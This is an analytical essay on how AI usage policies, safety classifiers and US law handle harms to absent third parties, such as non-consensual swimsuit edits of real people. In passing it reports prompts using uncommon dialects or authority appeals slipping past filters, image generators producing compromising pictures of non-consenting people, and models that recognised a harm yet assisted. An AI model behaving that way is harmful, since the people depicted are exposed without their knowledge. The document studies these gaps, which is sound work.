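# Content-Type Categories and Harms to Absent Third Parties in AI Usage Policies

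## Sorting harm by content and by who is affected

Developers of AI systems publish usage policies, also called acceptable use policies, which set rules on what people may do with those systems. The policies bind users because developers write them into their terms of service or model licences. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct prohibited uses. Many of the prohibitions rest on content-type categories, which classify material by what it shows or says, such as sexual, violent or hateful content. Sorting this way suits a company that has to judge a huge number of requests, because it can inspect the material directly. But some harms depend on facts about people, such as whom a picture shows and whether that person agreed to it. It remains an open question whether sorting by content systematically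 misses those harms, or whether companies miss them through ordinary mistakes in applying good rules.

One user asks for a sexually explicit story about two imaginary adults. Another uploads a photograph of a colleague in office clothes and asks for a version that puts her in a swimsuit. She is easy to recognise in the result and doesn't know about it. A rule against sexually explicit material blocks the story but may well allow the picture, which contains no nudity and resembles those in any swimwear catalogue. Yet the story exposes nobody, while the colleague now works beside someone who has a sexualised picture of her and can share it around the office.

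People do make requests like the second one. Nudification means altering a photograph of a real person so that they appear undressed or nearly so. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the practice on the message board 4chan, found that most targets were not celebrities and that people asking for such images named acquaintances and friends. One photograph is enough, and some services charge as little as six US cents per image. The swimsuit version does not require specialist tools. Salon (2026) reported in January that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, would not show people naked but did follow instructions to put women in very little clothing.

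Adding two more requests makes the trouble with the explicitness rule easier to see.

| Request | Sexually explicit? | Real person who has not agreed? | Effect of a rule against explicit material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story about invented adults | Yes | No | Stops it, though it exposes nobody |
| Nude edit of the colleague's photograph | Yes | Yes | Stops it, and prevents a harm |
| Swimsuit edit of the colleague's photograph | No | Yes | Lets it through, and misses a harm |
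| Swimsuit edit of the user's own photograph | No | No | Lets it through, harmlessly |

The last two rows matter most. Their pictures could have the same pose, lighting and swimwear, and differ only in whose body they show. If a developer tightened the rule enough to block the colleague's picture, users would also be unable to edit pictures of themselves.

### The people and the terms

The colleague is an absent third party, which means a real person who is affected by a request or its output, is neither the user nor the operator (the business that runs the product), and cannot speak in the conversation. She is also a depicted person, which means a real, identifiable individual whom an output shows, voices or describes. People often fit both categories, but not always. A user who edits a selfie is depicted but is present in the conversation. A man whose former partner asks for software to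 track his phone is an absent third party, even though the code doesn't depict him.

A consent condition is a clause that allows or prohibits a use depending on whether the affected person agreed to it. For example, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits tracking or monitoring people without their consent.

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) covers real or synthetic intimate images of a person that someone makes or shares without that person's agreement. The category combines a consent condition ("non-consensual") with a content type ("intimate"). *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) uses NCII as its umbrella term but notes that researchers have no agreed definition, and that "intimate" and "explicit" mark different scopes. That leaves it unclear whether the swimsuit edit counts as NCII. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy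 and Technology raised the same doubt about US law in CyberScoop's *‘Elon Musk is playing with fire’*: a nude image may meet the legal definition of an intimate depiction, "but someone in a bikini may not be." So a ban on NCII does not settle the colleague's case, because the picture may not count as intimate even though she plainly did not agree to it.

### Two errors, and who notices them

A system can allow a harmful use or block a harmless one. Blocking the erotic story is a mistake only if the rule aims to protect people from harm. Developers may ban erotica for reasons unrelated to third parties, such as the age of their users or the kind of product they want to sell. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which governs the Claude models, prohibits sexually explicit content outright and lists NCII separately. In Klyman's 2024 sample, the only sexual content that Meta and Mistral banned was content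 involving prostitution or sexual violence, so their policies would have allowed the story.

The two errors affect different people. The user whose story the system refuses knows it immediately and can rephrase, complain or go elsewhere, but the colleague may never find out about the picture. Google does accept complaints from people whose likeness (their recognisable face, body or voice) another user has generated or altered in its Gemini app without their explicit consent. To complain, she would have to come across the picture, have a personal Google account, be at least 18 and live somewhere that Google's selfie verification works. A developer that learned about its mistakes mainly from user feedback would therefore probably hear far more about wrongly blocked requests than about people like her.

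### Three places where a miss can occur

People enforcing a policy have grounds to stop the swimsuit edit only if a clause covers it, and a clause may cover only part of the problem. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity." A photorealistic swimsuit edit seems to fall under that. The same edit with "FAKE" stamped across it arguably does not, although OpenAI's separate bans on harassment and non-consensual intimate content might still apply. Ding and Suresh (2025) point out in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* that many nudifying tools already label their output as fake, and that even with that label, the images damage reputations and relationships and drive people away from online life.

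The second place is the safety classifier, a model that labels prompts or outputs by category so that a system can block, allow or review them. Its categories need not match the policy's. Google's *Abuse monitoring* page for developers describes automated scanning for violations "such as" hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content, all of them content types except perhaps harassment. Those are only examples, and Google does not ignore consent, since the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* mentions detecting the use of someone's image without consent. But consent is hard to detect. Ding and Suresh contrast adult images with child sexual abuse material, where consent is never at issue and developers can compare images against databases of known illegal ones. An adult's image doesn't show whether the adult agreed. Benj Edwards described an example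 in *OpenAI's new ChatGPT image generator makes faking photos easy* in December 2025. OpenAI's filter usually blocked sexual or violent images, but users could still make embarrassing pictures of people without their consent, which OpenAI's terms forbid.

Classifiers also err by blocking content that the policy allows. Anthropic tells users that a block does not by itself mean they have broken the policy.

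The third place is the model's own judgement. Klyman distinguishes usage policies, which apply to users, from model behaviour policies, which apply to the model. Developers instil these behaviour policies partly through training, and some publish them as a model specification. Anthropic's guidance, in the version reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), directs Claude to weigh the wellbeing of third parties when it conflicts with what users want. A conversational model can have more information than a filter that receives only a finished picture, because the user may have mentioned that the woman is a colleague or that she must not find out. But Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety for Whom?* that models often recognised a harm and assisted anyway.

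OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes how these layers handle a request. First, a language model checks the request against policy and can refuse it. A second model, called a safety reasoning model, then examines the text and any uploaded photograph. If it finds no violation, the generator produces the image, and the safety reasoning model inspects the result before the user sees it. The colleague's photograph would go through all these checks. The outcome of each check depends on how well it works and what it checks for.

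Figures for the previous version suggest how much each layer contributes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. An automated grader judged that 685 of the 3,112 resulting images broke the rules. The check on images would have caught 598 of them and the check on prompts 529. Together they would have caught 658 and missed 27. When the model reasoned before drawing, 6.7% of its images were forbidden, compared with 22.0% when it did not. OpenAI attributes this to training the model to turn a harmful request into a safe one, which suggests that the model's own judgement prevents some forbidden images independently of the filters.

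### Harms that involve no sexual image

Doxxing, which means exposing someone's private details so that others can harass them, may involve only a street address that would be harmless on a wedding list. A forged message from a manager reads like any other office email. Covert tracking can produce a plain table of the times a woman leaves her gym. A poem mocking a classmate's stammer may contain no word that a filter for hate or violence would catch. The sentence "he was dismissed for theft" is fair reporting about one man and a smear about another.

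Anthropic's policy has clauses that bear on all five, and other usage policies also cover more than types of content. In Klyman's count, 26 of the 30 policies prohibited harassment or abuse and 21 addressed privacy, though only seven mentioned surveillance. It is harder to establish how far the clauses about people reach, and whether the classifiers and models behind the policies follow them.

Consent also matters less in some of these cases than the swimsuit example suggests. It decides most cases of tracking, but false claims are judged by whether the statement is true, so adding a consent condition to every rule about images would not cover an invented accusation. Impersonation depends largely on whether it deceives the audience, so Anthropic exempts clearly disclosed parody. Doxxing depends a good deal on the purpose of sharing the information.

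### What would count as a systematic miss

A rule has a definitional gap if a harmful request would get through even when the rule is applied exactly as written. If applying the rule correctly would have stopped the request, the miss is an enforcement failure. A miss is systematic, in the sense that matters for judging content-type categories, when it follows from a definitional gap. Klyman cites research in which prompts using uncommon dialects or appeals to authority got past safety filters. These techniques work on requests for malware as well as on requests for pictures of colleagues, so their success is weak evidence about whether the categories are the right ones.

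A related problem gives a clear example of a gap in category definitions. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) reviews 174 published category definitions from 17 safety systems, benchmarks and policies. Of the 144 that were clear enough to classify, 104 described the model's output, 25 the user's intent and 15 the user's own situation or the effect on the user. None covered a child telling a chatbot that someone is hurting them, so even a classifier that applied the categories perfectly would have no label for that disclosure. Child abuse appeared repeatedly, but as something a model must not encourage or depict.

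The two researchers then sent five invented disclosures to six consumer chatbots, and none of the 30 responses contained the open, non-leading follow-up question that child interviewers recommend. The test was small, and the chatbots may have responded poorly for reasons unrelated to the missing category. The child is also the user here, so the study does not show that harms to absent third parties are missed in the same way. It does give an example of such a gap, and it shows that reading definitions can be enough to find one.

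Enforcement failures are harder to distinguish from definitional gaps when third parties are involved, for two reasons. First, a policy may include a consent condition while the classifier that enforces it has only content types. Letting the swimsuit edit through is then an enforcement failure under the policy but a definitional gap in the classifier's categories, so it seems best to specify whether one means the policy or the classifier. Second, even a perfect reader may lack the facts needed to apply the policy. A ban on non-consensual images covers the colleague's case, but a reader who has only the photograph cannot tell that she did not agree.

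Ordinary safety scores do not resolve this. OpenAI's 27 missed images are those that broke its own rules, so if those rules permitted the swimsuit edit, the test would count the edit as safe. The report's categories can also hide the relevant cases. The Images 2.5 results list sexual content, hate, violence and several other types separately, but put "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" under "Other", together with religious satire and attempts to defeat the safeguards. The table therefore does not show how often a compromising picture of a real person got through.

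Comparing matched requests would give stronger evidence. One comparison keeps the requested picture the same and changes only whose photograph is used or whether that person agreed. The other keeps the unwilling colleague and changes only how much she is wearing. If a system's decisions change little in the first comparison but a lot in the second, its errors come from its categories, and enforcing those categories better would not remove them. If it makes scattered mistakes in both, weak enforcement is the more likely explanation.

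## Theoretical arguments about what content alone can show

Comparing matched requests can show that a system ignores who is depicted. Whether that is a mistake depends on what makes the colleague's picture wrong. Philosophers and lawyers were working on closely related questions before image generators existed.

### Contextual integrity

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) argues that surveillance can violate privacy even in public places. On this theory, gathering or passing on information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) explains that the early version of the theory had two kinds of norm. Norms of appropriateness cover the type of information people may reveal in a setting, so a patient tells a doctor about symptoms but not about salary. Norms of distribution cover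 where the information may go. A content category resembles a norm of appropriateness without the setting, and it does not cover where information may go.

*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) sets out the fuller version, in which describing a flow of information requires five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (whom the information is about), the information type, and the transmission principle. A transmission principle is the condition on which the information passes from sender to recipient, such as the subject's consent, confidentiality, sale or legal compulsion. Here are the parameters for two swimsuit edits.

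| Parameter | User edits own photograph | User edits colleague's photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Information type | Appearance in a swimsuit | Appearance in a swimsuit |
| Sender | The user | The user |
| Recipient | The image service | The image service |
| Subject | The user | The colleague |
| Transmission principle | The subject chose to send it | The subject does not know |

A content category specifies only the information type, which is the same in both columns. The two requests differ only in the last two rows.

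Nissenbaum objects to any account that bases privacy on one factor, such as whether the information is "sensitive". A street camera records only what passers-by could see anyway, but the people it films can no longer see who is watching them, so a transmission principle has changed. Nissenbaum also cites two large survey experiments she ran with Kirsten Martin, in which people responded to all five parameters. Descriptions that left some out were ambiguous, and different people filled the gaps differently. The description "an AI made a picture of a woman in a swimsuit" leaves similar gaps.

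The same objection applies to consent, since it is also a single factor. Nissenbaum notes that when the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained Facebook users' data, people were angry about who had received it as well as about the missing consent. A health authority may sometimes share a patient's diagnosis against the patient's wishes, because one purpose of medicine is to stop the spread of disease. So adding a consent condition to a content category would still leave parameters out. Even five parameters may be too few. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add how the information is used, and she is increasingly persuaded. Doxxing seems to support Datta's view, since someone can use the same address to send a wedding invitation or to direct a mob.

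The theory fits the photograph the user uploads better than the swimsuit picture the software generates. The upload moves real information about the colleague out of the setting where she shared it. But the software made up the body in the swimsuit picture, so it is odd to say that information about her body has reached anyone. Explaining what is wrong with the invented part requires another theory.

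### Sexual privacy

In *Sexual Privacy*, the legal scholar Danielle Citron (2019) defines sexual privacy as the social norms that govern access to, and information about, people's intimate lives. She argues that people need it to decide who sees their bodies, to form close relationships and to take part in life as equals. Citron concedes that a deepfake sex video does not show the victim's actual body, but argues that it still takes over her intimate identity by "creating a sexual identity not of the individual's own making". The wrong is that someone else decides this identity for her, and making the body more obviously fake would not change that.

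Citron's examples are pornographic, so applying her argument to a swimsuit extends it slightly. Her definition covers expectations about concealing the body that vary with the setting, and a woman who wears a bikini on the beach has not chosen to appear in one at work. Consent, Citron writes, "does not operate like an on-off switch". A tenant who lets in a handyman to fix a leak has not agreed to a hidden camera in the bathroom. By the same reasoning, the colleague who put her portrait on a staff page has agreed to very little else.

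Some feminist scholars told Citron and her co-author Mary Anne Franks that punishing people who post others' nude pictures would imply that women should be ashamed of their bodies. Citron answers that such a law is meant to let each person decide who sees their body. If she is right, a ban on nudity protects the wrong thing, because it treats the body as the problem and stops a woman from sharing a picture of herself as well as a man from sharing one without her consent.

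Sexual privacy covers only part of the harm to absent third parties. Citron recounts that after the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub wrote about political corruption, people circulated forged tweets in her name, a fake sex video and her home address. The video violated her sexual privacy, but the tweets and the address wronged her in other ways, and a filter for sexual content would have let both through.

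### Harm, offence and consent

The philosopher of law Joel Feinberg asked what conduct a state may make criminal. *Harm to Self* (Feinberg, 1986) summarises his answer, which depends on distinguishing harm from offence. One person harms another, in the sense relevant to law, by setting back the other's interests in a way that violates the other's rights. Offence is a disliked state of mind, such as disgust or embarrassment, that someone else's wrongful conduct causes. Both give the state a reason to act, but for offence the state must weigh the offence's seriousness, and how easily people could have avoided it, against the value of the conduct.

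Consent can cancel either harm or offence, under what Feinberg calls the Volenti standard: "one cannot be wronged by that to which one consents". A boxer with a broken nose has suffered a setback but no wrong, because he agreed to the fight. The consent must come from the audience in the case of offence, and from the person whose interests are at stake in the case of harm. Someone who asks a chatbot for an erotic story has agreed to read it, so the story does not wrongly offend its reader. Someone who asks for the swimsuit edit has likewise agreed to see it, but the edit can still wrong the colleague, because the user cannot waive her rights.

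A rule against explicit material therefore mostly prevents offence, and there is little offence to prevent when an adult has privately asked for it. Brubaker (1986), reviewing Feinberg's earlier volume *Offense to Others*, reports that Feinberg would allow controls on pornography only so far as they protect children and unwilling audiences. Feinberg's limit applies to criminal law, so a company may still decline to write erotica, but if he is right, the refusal protects nobody outside the conversation.

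It is less clear whether the colleague is harmed if the user keeps the picture private and she never hears of it. Feinberg's definition of harm excludes wrongs that set back no interest. Kirkpatrick's *Deepfakes at Face Value* (2026) argues that deepfakes can be wrong even when they cause no harm, because they usurp people's authority over the use of their own image. Kirkpatrick distinguishes this from artistic depiction, so a painter who works from memory need not commit the same wrong. Feinberg might not need this extra principle, since he accepts that events after people die can harm them by defeating interests they had in life. If the dead can be harmed without knowing it, so can the colleague, provided she has an interest in how people use her picture. Critics object that "interests" is no clearer than "harm", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*.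 The entry also describes Joseph Raz's rival definition, on which to harm people is to diminish their prospects, and a picture that stays on one phone may not diminish the colleague's.

On all of these accounts, the picture's content alone doesn't determine whether it wrongs her. On Raz's account, the answer also depends on what the user does with the picture afterwards.

Consent can fail because of coercion, false belief or incapacity, and Feinberg gives whole chapters to these failures. A box that the user ticks to say "she agreed" records only the user's claim about her consent. Sometimes the person depicted cannot be asked. The Partnership on AI's *From Principles to Practices* (2024) discusses creative projects that depicted people who had died or been kidnapped. The human rights group WITNESS, which contributed one of the cases, wanted creators to seek consent but opposed making it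 mandatory, since consent is sometimes impossible to get or irrelevant.

### The error that a content filter cannot avoid

These arguments share a structure that can be stated exactly with basic probability. Let y be 1 if a request is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. Let x be the content a filter receives, and r the facts about the affected person, including whether that person consented. Suppose y depends on both x and r, and let p(x) be the share of requests with content x that are harmful.

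A filter that receives only x has no basis for treating two cases with the same content differently. If it blocks everything with content x, it is wrong about the harmless cases, a share of 1 − p(x). If it allows everything, it is wrong about the harmful ones, a share of p(x). The better choice is wrong in min(p(x), 1 − p(x)) of cases. Averaging over all the requests that arrive, which is what E stands for, gives a floor:

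error ≥ E[min(p(x), 1 − p(x))]

Statisticians call the right-hand side the Bayes error. A filter that chooses at random between decision rules can't get below it, because its error is a weighted average of the errors of those rules. A larger model or more training data can't get below it either, as long as the filter still receives the same x.

Any rule that judges cases by content alone has a minimum error rate, which depends on p(x), the share of cases with content x that are harmful. This minimum is highest when half the cases with the same content are harmful. It is zero when content alone determines whether a case is harmful, as it does for child sexual abuse material, because p(x) is then 0 or 1.

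The strength of the argument depends on what counts as x. A picture may contain traces of r, such as an office lanyard, and a conversation may contain a remark that the woman would be furious if she knew. A category label such as "swimwear" omits those traces, so the minimum error rate of a filter that uses only the label is at least as high as that of a filter that uses the whole picture. The argument is therefore strongest against systems that reduce a request to a label, and it doesn't show that a model with access to the whole conversation must fail.

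In a hypothetical example, a service receives 10,000 swimsuit edits that its filter cannot tell apart, and in 1,000 of them the person shown did not agree to the edit. If those 1,000 count as harmful and the rest as harmless, p(x) is 0.1. Blocking every edit wrongly stops 9,000 harmless ones, while allowing every edit lets through 1,000 harmful ones. If both kinds of error matter equally, the best filter that uses content alone allows every edit. It is right 90% of the time but prevents none of the harm.

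A rule could also use a signal about the person, such as what the user has said or whether the face in the photograph matches the user's own. If the signal catches 80% of the harmful cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others, the rule misses 200 harms and wrongly stops 450 edits, making 650 errors instead of 1,000. Of the 1,250 edits it stops, 36% are harmless.

Few people would say that the two errors matter equally. Let a missed harm count k times as much as a wrongly stopped edit.

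| Approach | Harms let through | Harmless edits stopped | Cost if k = 1 | Cost if k = 20 | Cost if k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow all | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Block all | 0 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Use the signal | 200 | 450 | 650 | 4,450 | 10,450 |

A filter that uses only content should block when p(x) is greater than 1/(1 + k), which here means when k is above 9. Using the signal is the best of the three approaches for k between about 0.6 and 43. Above 43, the 200 harms the signal misses outweigh the 8,550 extra harmless edits a complete ban would block. So a broad content ban can be the right policy even for someone who agrees that consent is what matters, if they think the harm is grave enough and the available signals are too weak.

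The result also depends on how common the harm is. If only 100 of the 10,000 edits were non-consensual, the same signal would catch 80 of them and wrongly stop 495 others. Using the signal would then be worse than allowing every edit unless k was above about 6. Developers probably don't know the true share of non-consensual edits, since many victims never find out.

Content still often indicates how bad a harm would be if there were one. A fake nude of the colleague would presumably hurt her more than a fake swimsuit picture, so k should be higher for nudes. A sensible system could use content to judge how bad the harm would be, and use facts about the person to judge whether there is a victim.

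### The case for content categories

The floor is a reason not to rely on content alone. Whether to consider anything else as well depends on the drawbacks of doing so, and content categories have real advantages here. A user can tell beforehand whether a picture will contain nudity, and a filter can check for it without looking anything up. An auditor can relabel a thousand stored pictures and count the filter's mistakes, but to audit consent decisions, the auditor would have to contact a thousand strangers or trust the company's records.

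Legal scholars have debated similar trade-offs between rules and standards. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes the two by whether lawmakers or judges decide what the law requires before people act, as with a rule, or afterwards, as with a standard. "No nudity" is a rule, while "nothing that degrades a real person" is a standard. Rules typically cost more to write but less to apply, both for the people deciding how to behave and for whoever judges them later. This favours rules for most of what an AI service does, because the company can spread the cost of writing a rule over millions of requests.

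An argument for rules over standards doesn't necessarily favour content categories, because Kaplow treats a rule's level of detail as a separate question from whether it is a rule or a standard. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) examines how finely a rule should distinguish kinds of behaviour, given the cost of information. "No swimsuit edits of another person without that person's agreement" is still a rule, but a more detailed one. It is easy for the user to apply, since the user normally knows whether the other person agreed, but hard for a filter, which doesn't. This may partly explain why policies addressed to users include consent conditions while classifiers look for types of content.

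Detail can also make decisions more predictable. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) used an AI model to audit moderators' decisions on r/AskReddit, a large question forum, and varied only how much of the rules' text the model received. The share of ambiguous decisions fell from 18.2% with only the rules' titles to 7.4% with the full text, and from 32.0% to 10.2% for removals alone. But the extra detail concerned posts that the model could read. A more detailed rule about a stranger's consent would not help a filter that cannot check whether the stranger consented.

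Simple prohibitions may also be easier for models to follow. *BMMS* (2026), a study of how well language models comply with written policies, remarks that frontier models obey rules requiring outright refusal more reliably than other rules. The study did not test this, because it excluded 88 rules whose tests would have required asking for forbidden content.

Contextual integrity can be criticized as unpredictable. Diamantis (2025) argues in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that the theory is too indeterminate to serve as a legal test. Judges would have to choose which familiar setting a new practice resembles and then weigh broad values, and over time the companies with the best lawyers would win those arguments. The problem seems worse when an AI developer applies the theory to its own product, because the developer has an interest in the outcome it is judging. Even researchers find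 the theory hard to apply properly. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) complain in *Position* that work applying it to language models neglects its basic tenets.

Nissenbaum gives a partial answer herself by allowing designers to fix some parameters in advance when the circumstances are narrow enough. An app for sharing among friends could adopt the subject's consent as its only transmission principle, and in a carefully defined setting it might make sense to sort information into just two categories. A photo editor seems a plausible candidate for such simplification. Its designers could derive a fixed consent rule from the theory once, so users would not have to argue about context each time.

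The best argument for content categories may be that enforcing a consent rule can itself violate privacy. To confirm that the colleague agreed, a company would have to identify and contact her, or keep a register of faces and permissions. In Nissenbaum's terms, this is a new flow of information, with the colleague as subject and a company she may never have dealt with as recipient, and she has not agreed to that either. Comparing the uploaded photograph with a selfie of the user is less intrusive because it needn't identify anyone else. This check would clear users who edit photographs of themselves, but it would also block those editing a photograph of a friend who had agreed, and the company would be handling biometric data about its users.

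### Broad bans as a substitute for consent

A developer that wants to avoid consent checks could ban a class of content broad enough to include the harmful cases. This works well where nearly everything in the class is harmful or the harm is extreme. It works less well for swimwear, where the ban in the invented example stops nine harmless edits for each harmful one. In some of those nine, women are deciding how to present their own bodies, so the ban restricts some of the autonomy that Citron wants sexual privacy to protect.

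Wherever the ban stops, some similar pictures will fall just outside it. A user who is refused a picture of a colleague in a bikini can ask for the colleague in a wet shirt, or fully dressed in a suggestive pose. Each extension of the ban protects a few more victims but blocks many more ordinary photographs, because the probability of harm falls as the content becomes more ordinary.

A better substitute is to ban sexualised pictures of any real person, whether or not that person agreed. This rule allows the erotic story and prohibits the swimsuit edit, and nobody has to verify consent. But it is no longer a pure content category, because it depends on whether the depicted person exists. That is much easier to establish than consent, since an uploaded photograph is strong evidence that the person is real. The rule also prevents people from getting such pictures of themselves when they want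 them.

For harms in text, there is hardly any such substitute. A service could not ban street addresses, emails from managers or statements that someone lost a job for theft, because almost every instance is innocent. If one in 10,000 such requests were harmful (p(x) = 1/10,000), a ban would make sense only if missing that one were worse than wrongly refusing the other 9,999. To catch the forged email or the covert tracking log, a system has to use some information about the people involved.

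## How the law classifies harms to depicted people

The law can restrict a picture because of what it shows or because of the harm it does to someone. Obscenity law is concerned with what a work shows, while defamation and privacy law protect a particular person, even if the picture shows her fully clothed. Recent laws on intimate images combine the two approaches. The offence depends on consent, but most of these laws apply only if the picture exposes enough of the body. The swimsuit edit of the colleague's photograph usually does not expose enough to qualify.

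### Obscenity and child abuse imagery

Obscenity in American law is close to a pure content category. In *Miller v. California* (1973), the US Supreme Court allowed states to ban a work as obscene only if it meets three conditions. The average person, applying community standards, must find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex. The work must depict, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines. It must also lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. None of these conditions depends on who is in the work or whether they agreed to appear. The Court added in *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974) that nudity alone does not make a film obscene, so even a stolen nude photograph of the colleague would normally not be obscene, and the swimsuit edit plainly would not be.

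The law on child abuse imagery is based on harm to the children depicted rather than on obscenity. *New York v. Ferber* (1982) concerned a bookshop owner who sold two films of young boys to an undercover police officer. The jury acquitted him of promoting obscene material but convicted him under a separate law on sexual performances by children, which did not require the material to be obscene. The Supreme Court upheld that law, reasoning that such films record the abuse of real children, their circulation makes the harm worse, and selling them gives people a financial motive to abuse more children.

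In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on images that merely appeared to show minors, including entirely computer-generated ones, because making them need not involve abusing a child. The Court left in place a provision on morphed pictures, which are made by altering innocent photographs of real children. It remarked that these pictures affect real children's interests and so are closer to the films in *Ferber*. Two equally realistic pictures could therefore differ in legal status because only one depicts a real child. In *United States v. Hotaling* (2011), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who had pasted girls' faces onto the bodies of adult women.

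Consent is irrelevant when the person depicted is a child, because a child cannot give it. Federal child pornography law covers only pictures that show sexually explicit conduct, which includes a "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals or pubic area, so an ordinary beach photograph of a child is legal. But a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Knox* (1994) that pictures of clothed children can meet this definition. The videos in that case showed girls in swimsuits and leotards, and the camera zoomed in between their legs.

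### Torts that depend on the person

The colleague might instead sue the user in tort, the part of civil law that compensates people for wrongs. Several torts protect a person's reputation, privacy or identity, and none of them requires nudity. But they have other requirements, whose details vary by US state.

Defamation requires a false statement of fact about an identifiable person that reaches at least one other person and damages her reputation. A user who passed the edited swimsuit picture round the office as a real photograph might falsely imply that the colleague had posed for it. A court could still find that the picture did not damage her reputation, and a version stamped "FAKE" would not imply that she had posed. False light covers misleading portrayals that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, even if they do not damage the victim's reputation. But the user must have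 known that the portrayal was false, or recklessly ignored the possibility, and must have publicised it widely. A message to three friends would probably not be enough. Texas and Florida do not recognise false light as a tort.

The tort of disclosing private facts covers true information, so it fits poorly when software invented the body in the swimsuit. Intrusion upon seclusion covers prying into someone's private affairs, but the user may have started from the portrait on the staff page. The right of publicity lets people control commercial uses of their name and likeness. California's statute, for example, covers uses on products and in advertising. A nudification service that advertised itself with the colleague's picture could violate that statute, but a user who only kept the picture on a phone would not.

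So the swimsuit edit can fall outside all these torts for reasons unrelated to clothing, because liability depends on whether the user deceived anybody, how widely the picture spread and whether anyone profited from it. These are close to the facts about recipients and conditions that Nissenbaum says a content category leaves out. But a tort claim helps only after the harm, and only if the colleague discovers the picture, identifies the user and can afford to sue.

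### How courts upheld laws on real intimate images

By 2019 most US states had made it a crime to share real intimate pictures of someone without their consent. Defendants argued that these laws violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Two state supreme courts rejected the argument for different reasons.

In *State v. VanBuren* (2018), a woman had sent nude pictures of herself to a man through Facebook. The defendant got into the man's account, posted the pictures publicly and tagged the woman. The Vermont Supreme Court refused to treat the pictures as obscene or to create a new category of unprotected speech. It applied strict scrutiny, under which a law must serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. The court upheld the statute, finding a compelling interest in protecting people's privacy and noting that the statute required knowing disclosure,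 lack of consent and an intention to harm, and exempted matters of public concern. However, the court later ended the prosecution because the state had not shown that the woman could reasonably expect the man to keep her pictures private.

*People v. Austin* (2019) arose when nude pictures that a neighbour had sent to Bethany Austin's fiancé appeared on a tablet the couple shared. The engagement ended, he blamed Austin to relatives, and she sent them a letter containing the messages and pictures. The Illinois Supreme Court compared the state's law to rules on the confidentiality of medical records. It held that the law did not target content, since sharing the same picture with consent would be legal. The court therefore applied a less demanding test, which requires an important government interest and a reasonably close fit between that interest and the law. It upheld the statute even though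 the statute did not require intent to harm. Two dissenting justices objected that nobody can tell whether the statute applies without looking at what the picture shows.

The dissenters had a point, because the law considers content as well as consent. In Illinois, consent can legally distinguish two identical nude pictures, but only because both already meet the statute's requirement of nudity or sexual activity. Vermont's statute has a similar requirement. Such requirements also help these laws survive in court, because a narrower law restricts less speech. Legislators may therefore keep a content requirement to satisfy the constitution, without believing that pictures outside it are harmless. The First Amendment doesn't restrict private companies in this way, so an AI developer can ban sexualised pictures of real people without passing either test.

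Both cases involved authentic photographs. The courts' reasoning applies less well to forgeries, because a fake nude reveals no secret about the colleague's body. A law on forgeries could also rest on Citron's argument that the forger takes over a person's intimate identity, or on the Supreme Court's remark about morphed pictures of children. Neither establishes that US courts will uphold every law against sexual deepfakes of adults.

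### The Take It Down Act

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which became law on 19 May 2025, covers both real and forged intimate images. It created federal crimes for publishing such images and requires platforms to remove them. Under the Act, a "digital forgery" is an intimate visual depiction of an identifiable individual that someone has made or altered with software and that a reasonable person could not distinguish from an authentic one.

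*A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the Act takes its definition of "intimate visual depiction" from a 2022 statute that lets victims sue over real images. That definition lists uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or post-pubescent female nipple, certain depictions of sexual fluids, and sexually explicit conduct. The swimsuit edit meets, or could easily come to meet, most of the other elements of the offence of publishing a forgery of an adult.

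| Element of the offence | Swimsuit edit |
|---|---|
| Someone knowingly publishes it through an online service | Not while the user keeps it private |
| It is an intimate visual depiction | Normally not, because the swimsuit covers the listed parts |
| The person is identifiable | Yes |
| It looks authentic | Yes if photorealistic, doubtful if stamped "FAKE" |
| The person did not consent to publication | Yes |
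| The person did not voluntarily expose what it depicts in a public or commercial setting | Probably, though her own beach pictures could complicate this |
| It is not a matter of public concern | Yes |
| The publisher intends harm, or publication causes it | Likely if it circulates at work |

A user who posted the picture to humiliate her would therefore escape liability because of what it shows. The 2022 statute borrows its definition of sexually explicit conduct from child pornography law, so a prosecutor might use *Knox* to argue that a close-up of a clothed pubic area qualifies. That argument would not cover an ordinary swimsuit picture.

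Congress drafted the consent terms more carefully than the content threshold. It defined consent as "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization", free from force, fraud, duress, misrepresentation or coercion. Agreeing to the creation of an image, or sending it to someone, does not establish consent to its publication. Citron makes the same point with her example of the handyman. For authentic pictures of adults, prosecutors instead have to show that the defendant knew or should have known that the person depicted had a reasonable expectation of privacy when the picture was obtained or created.

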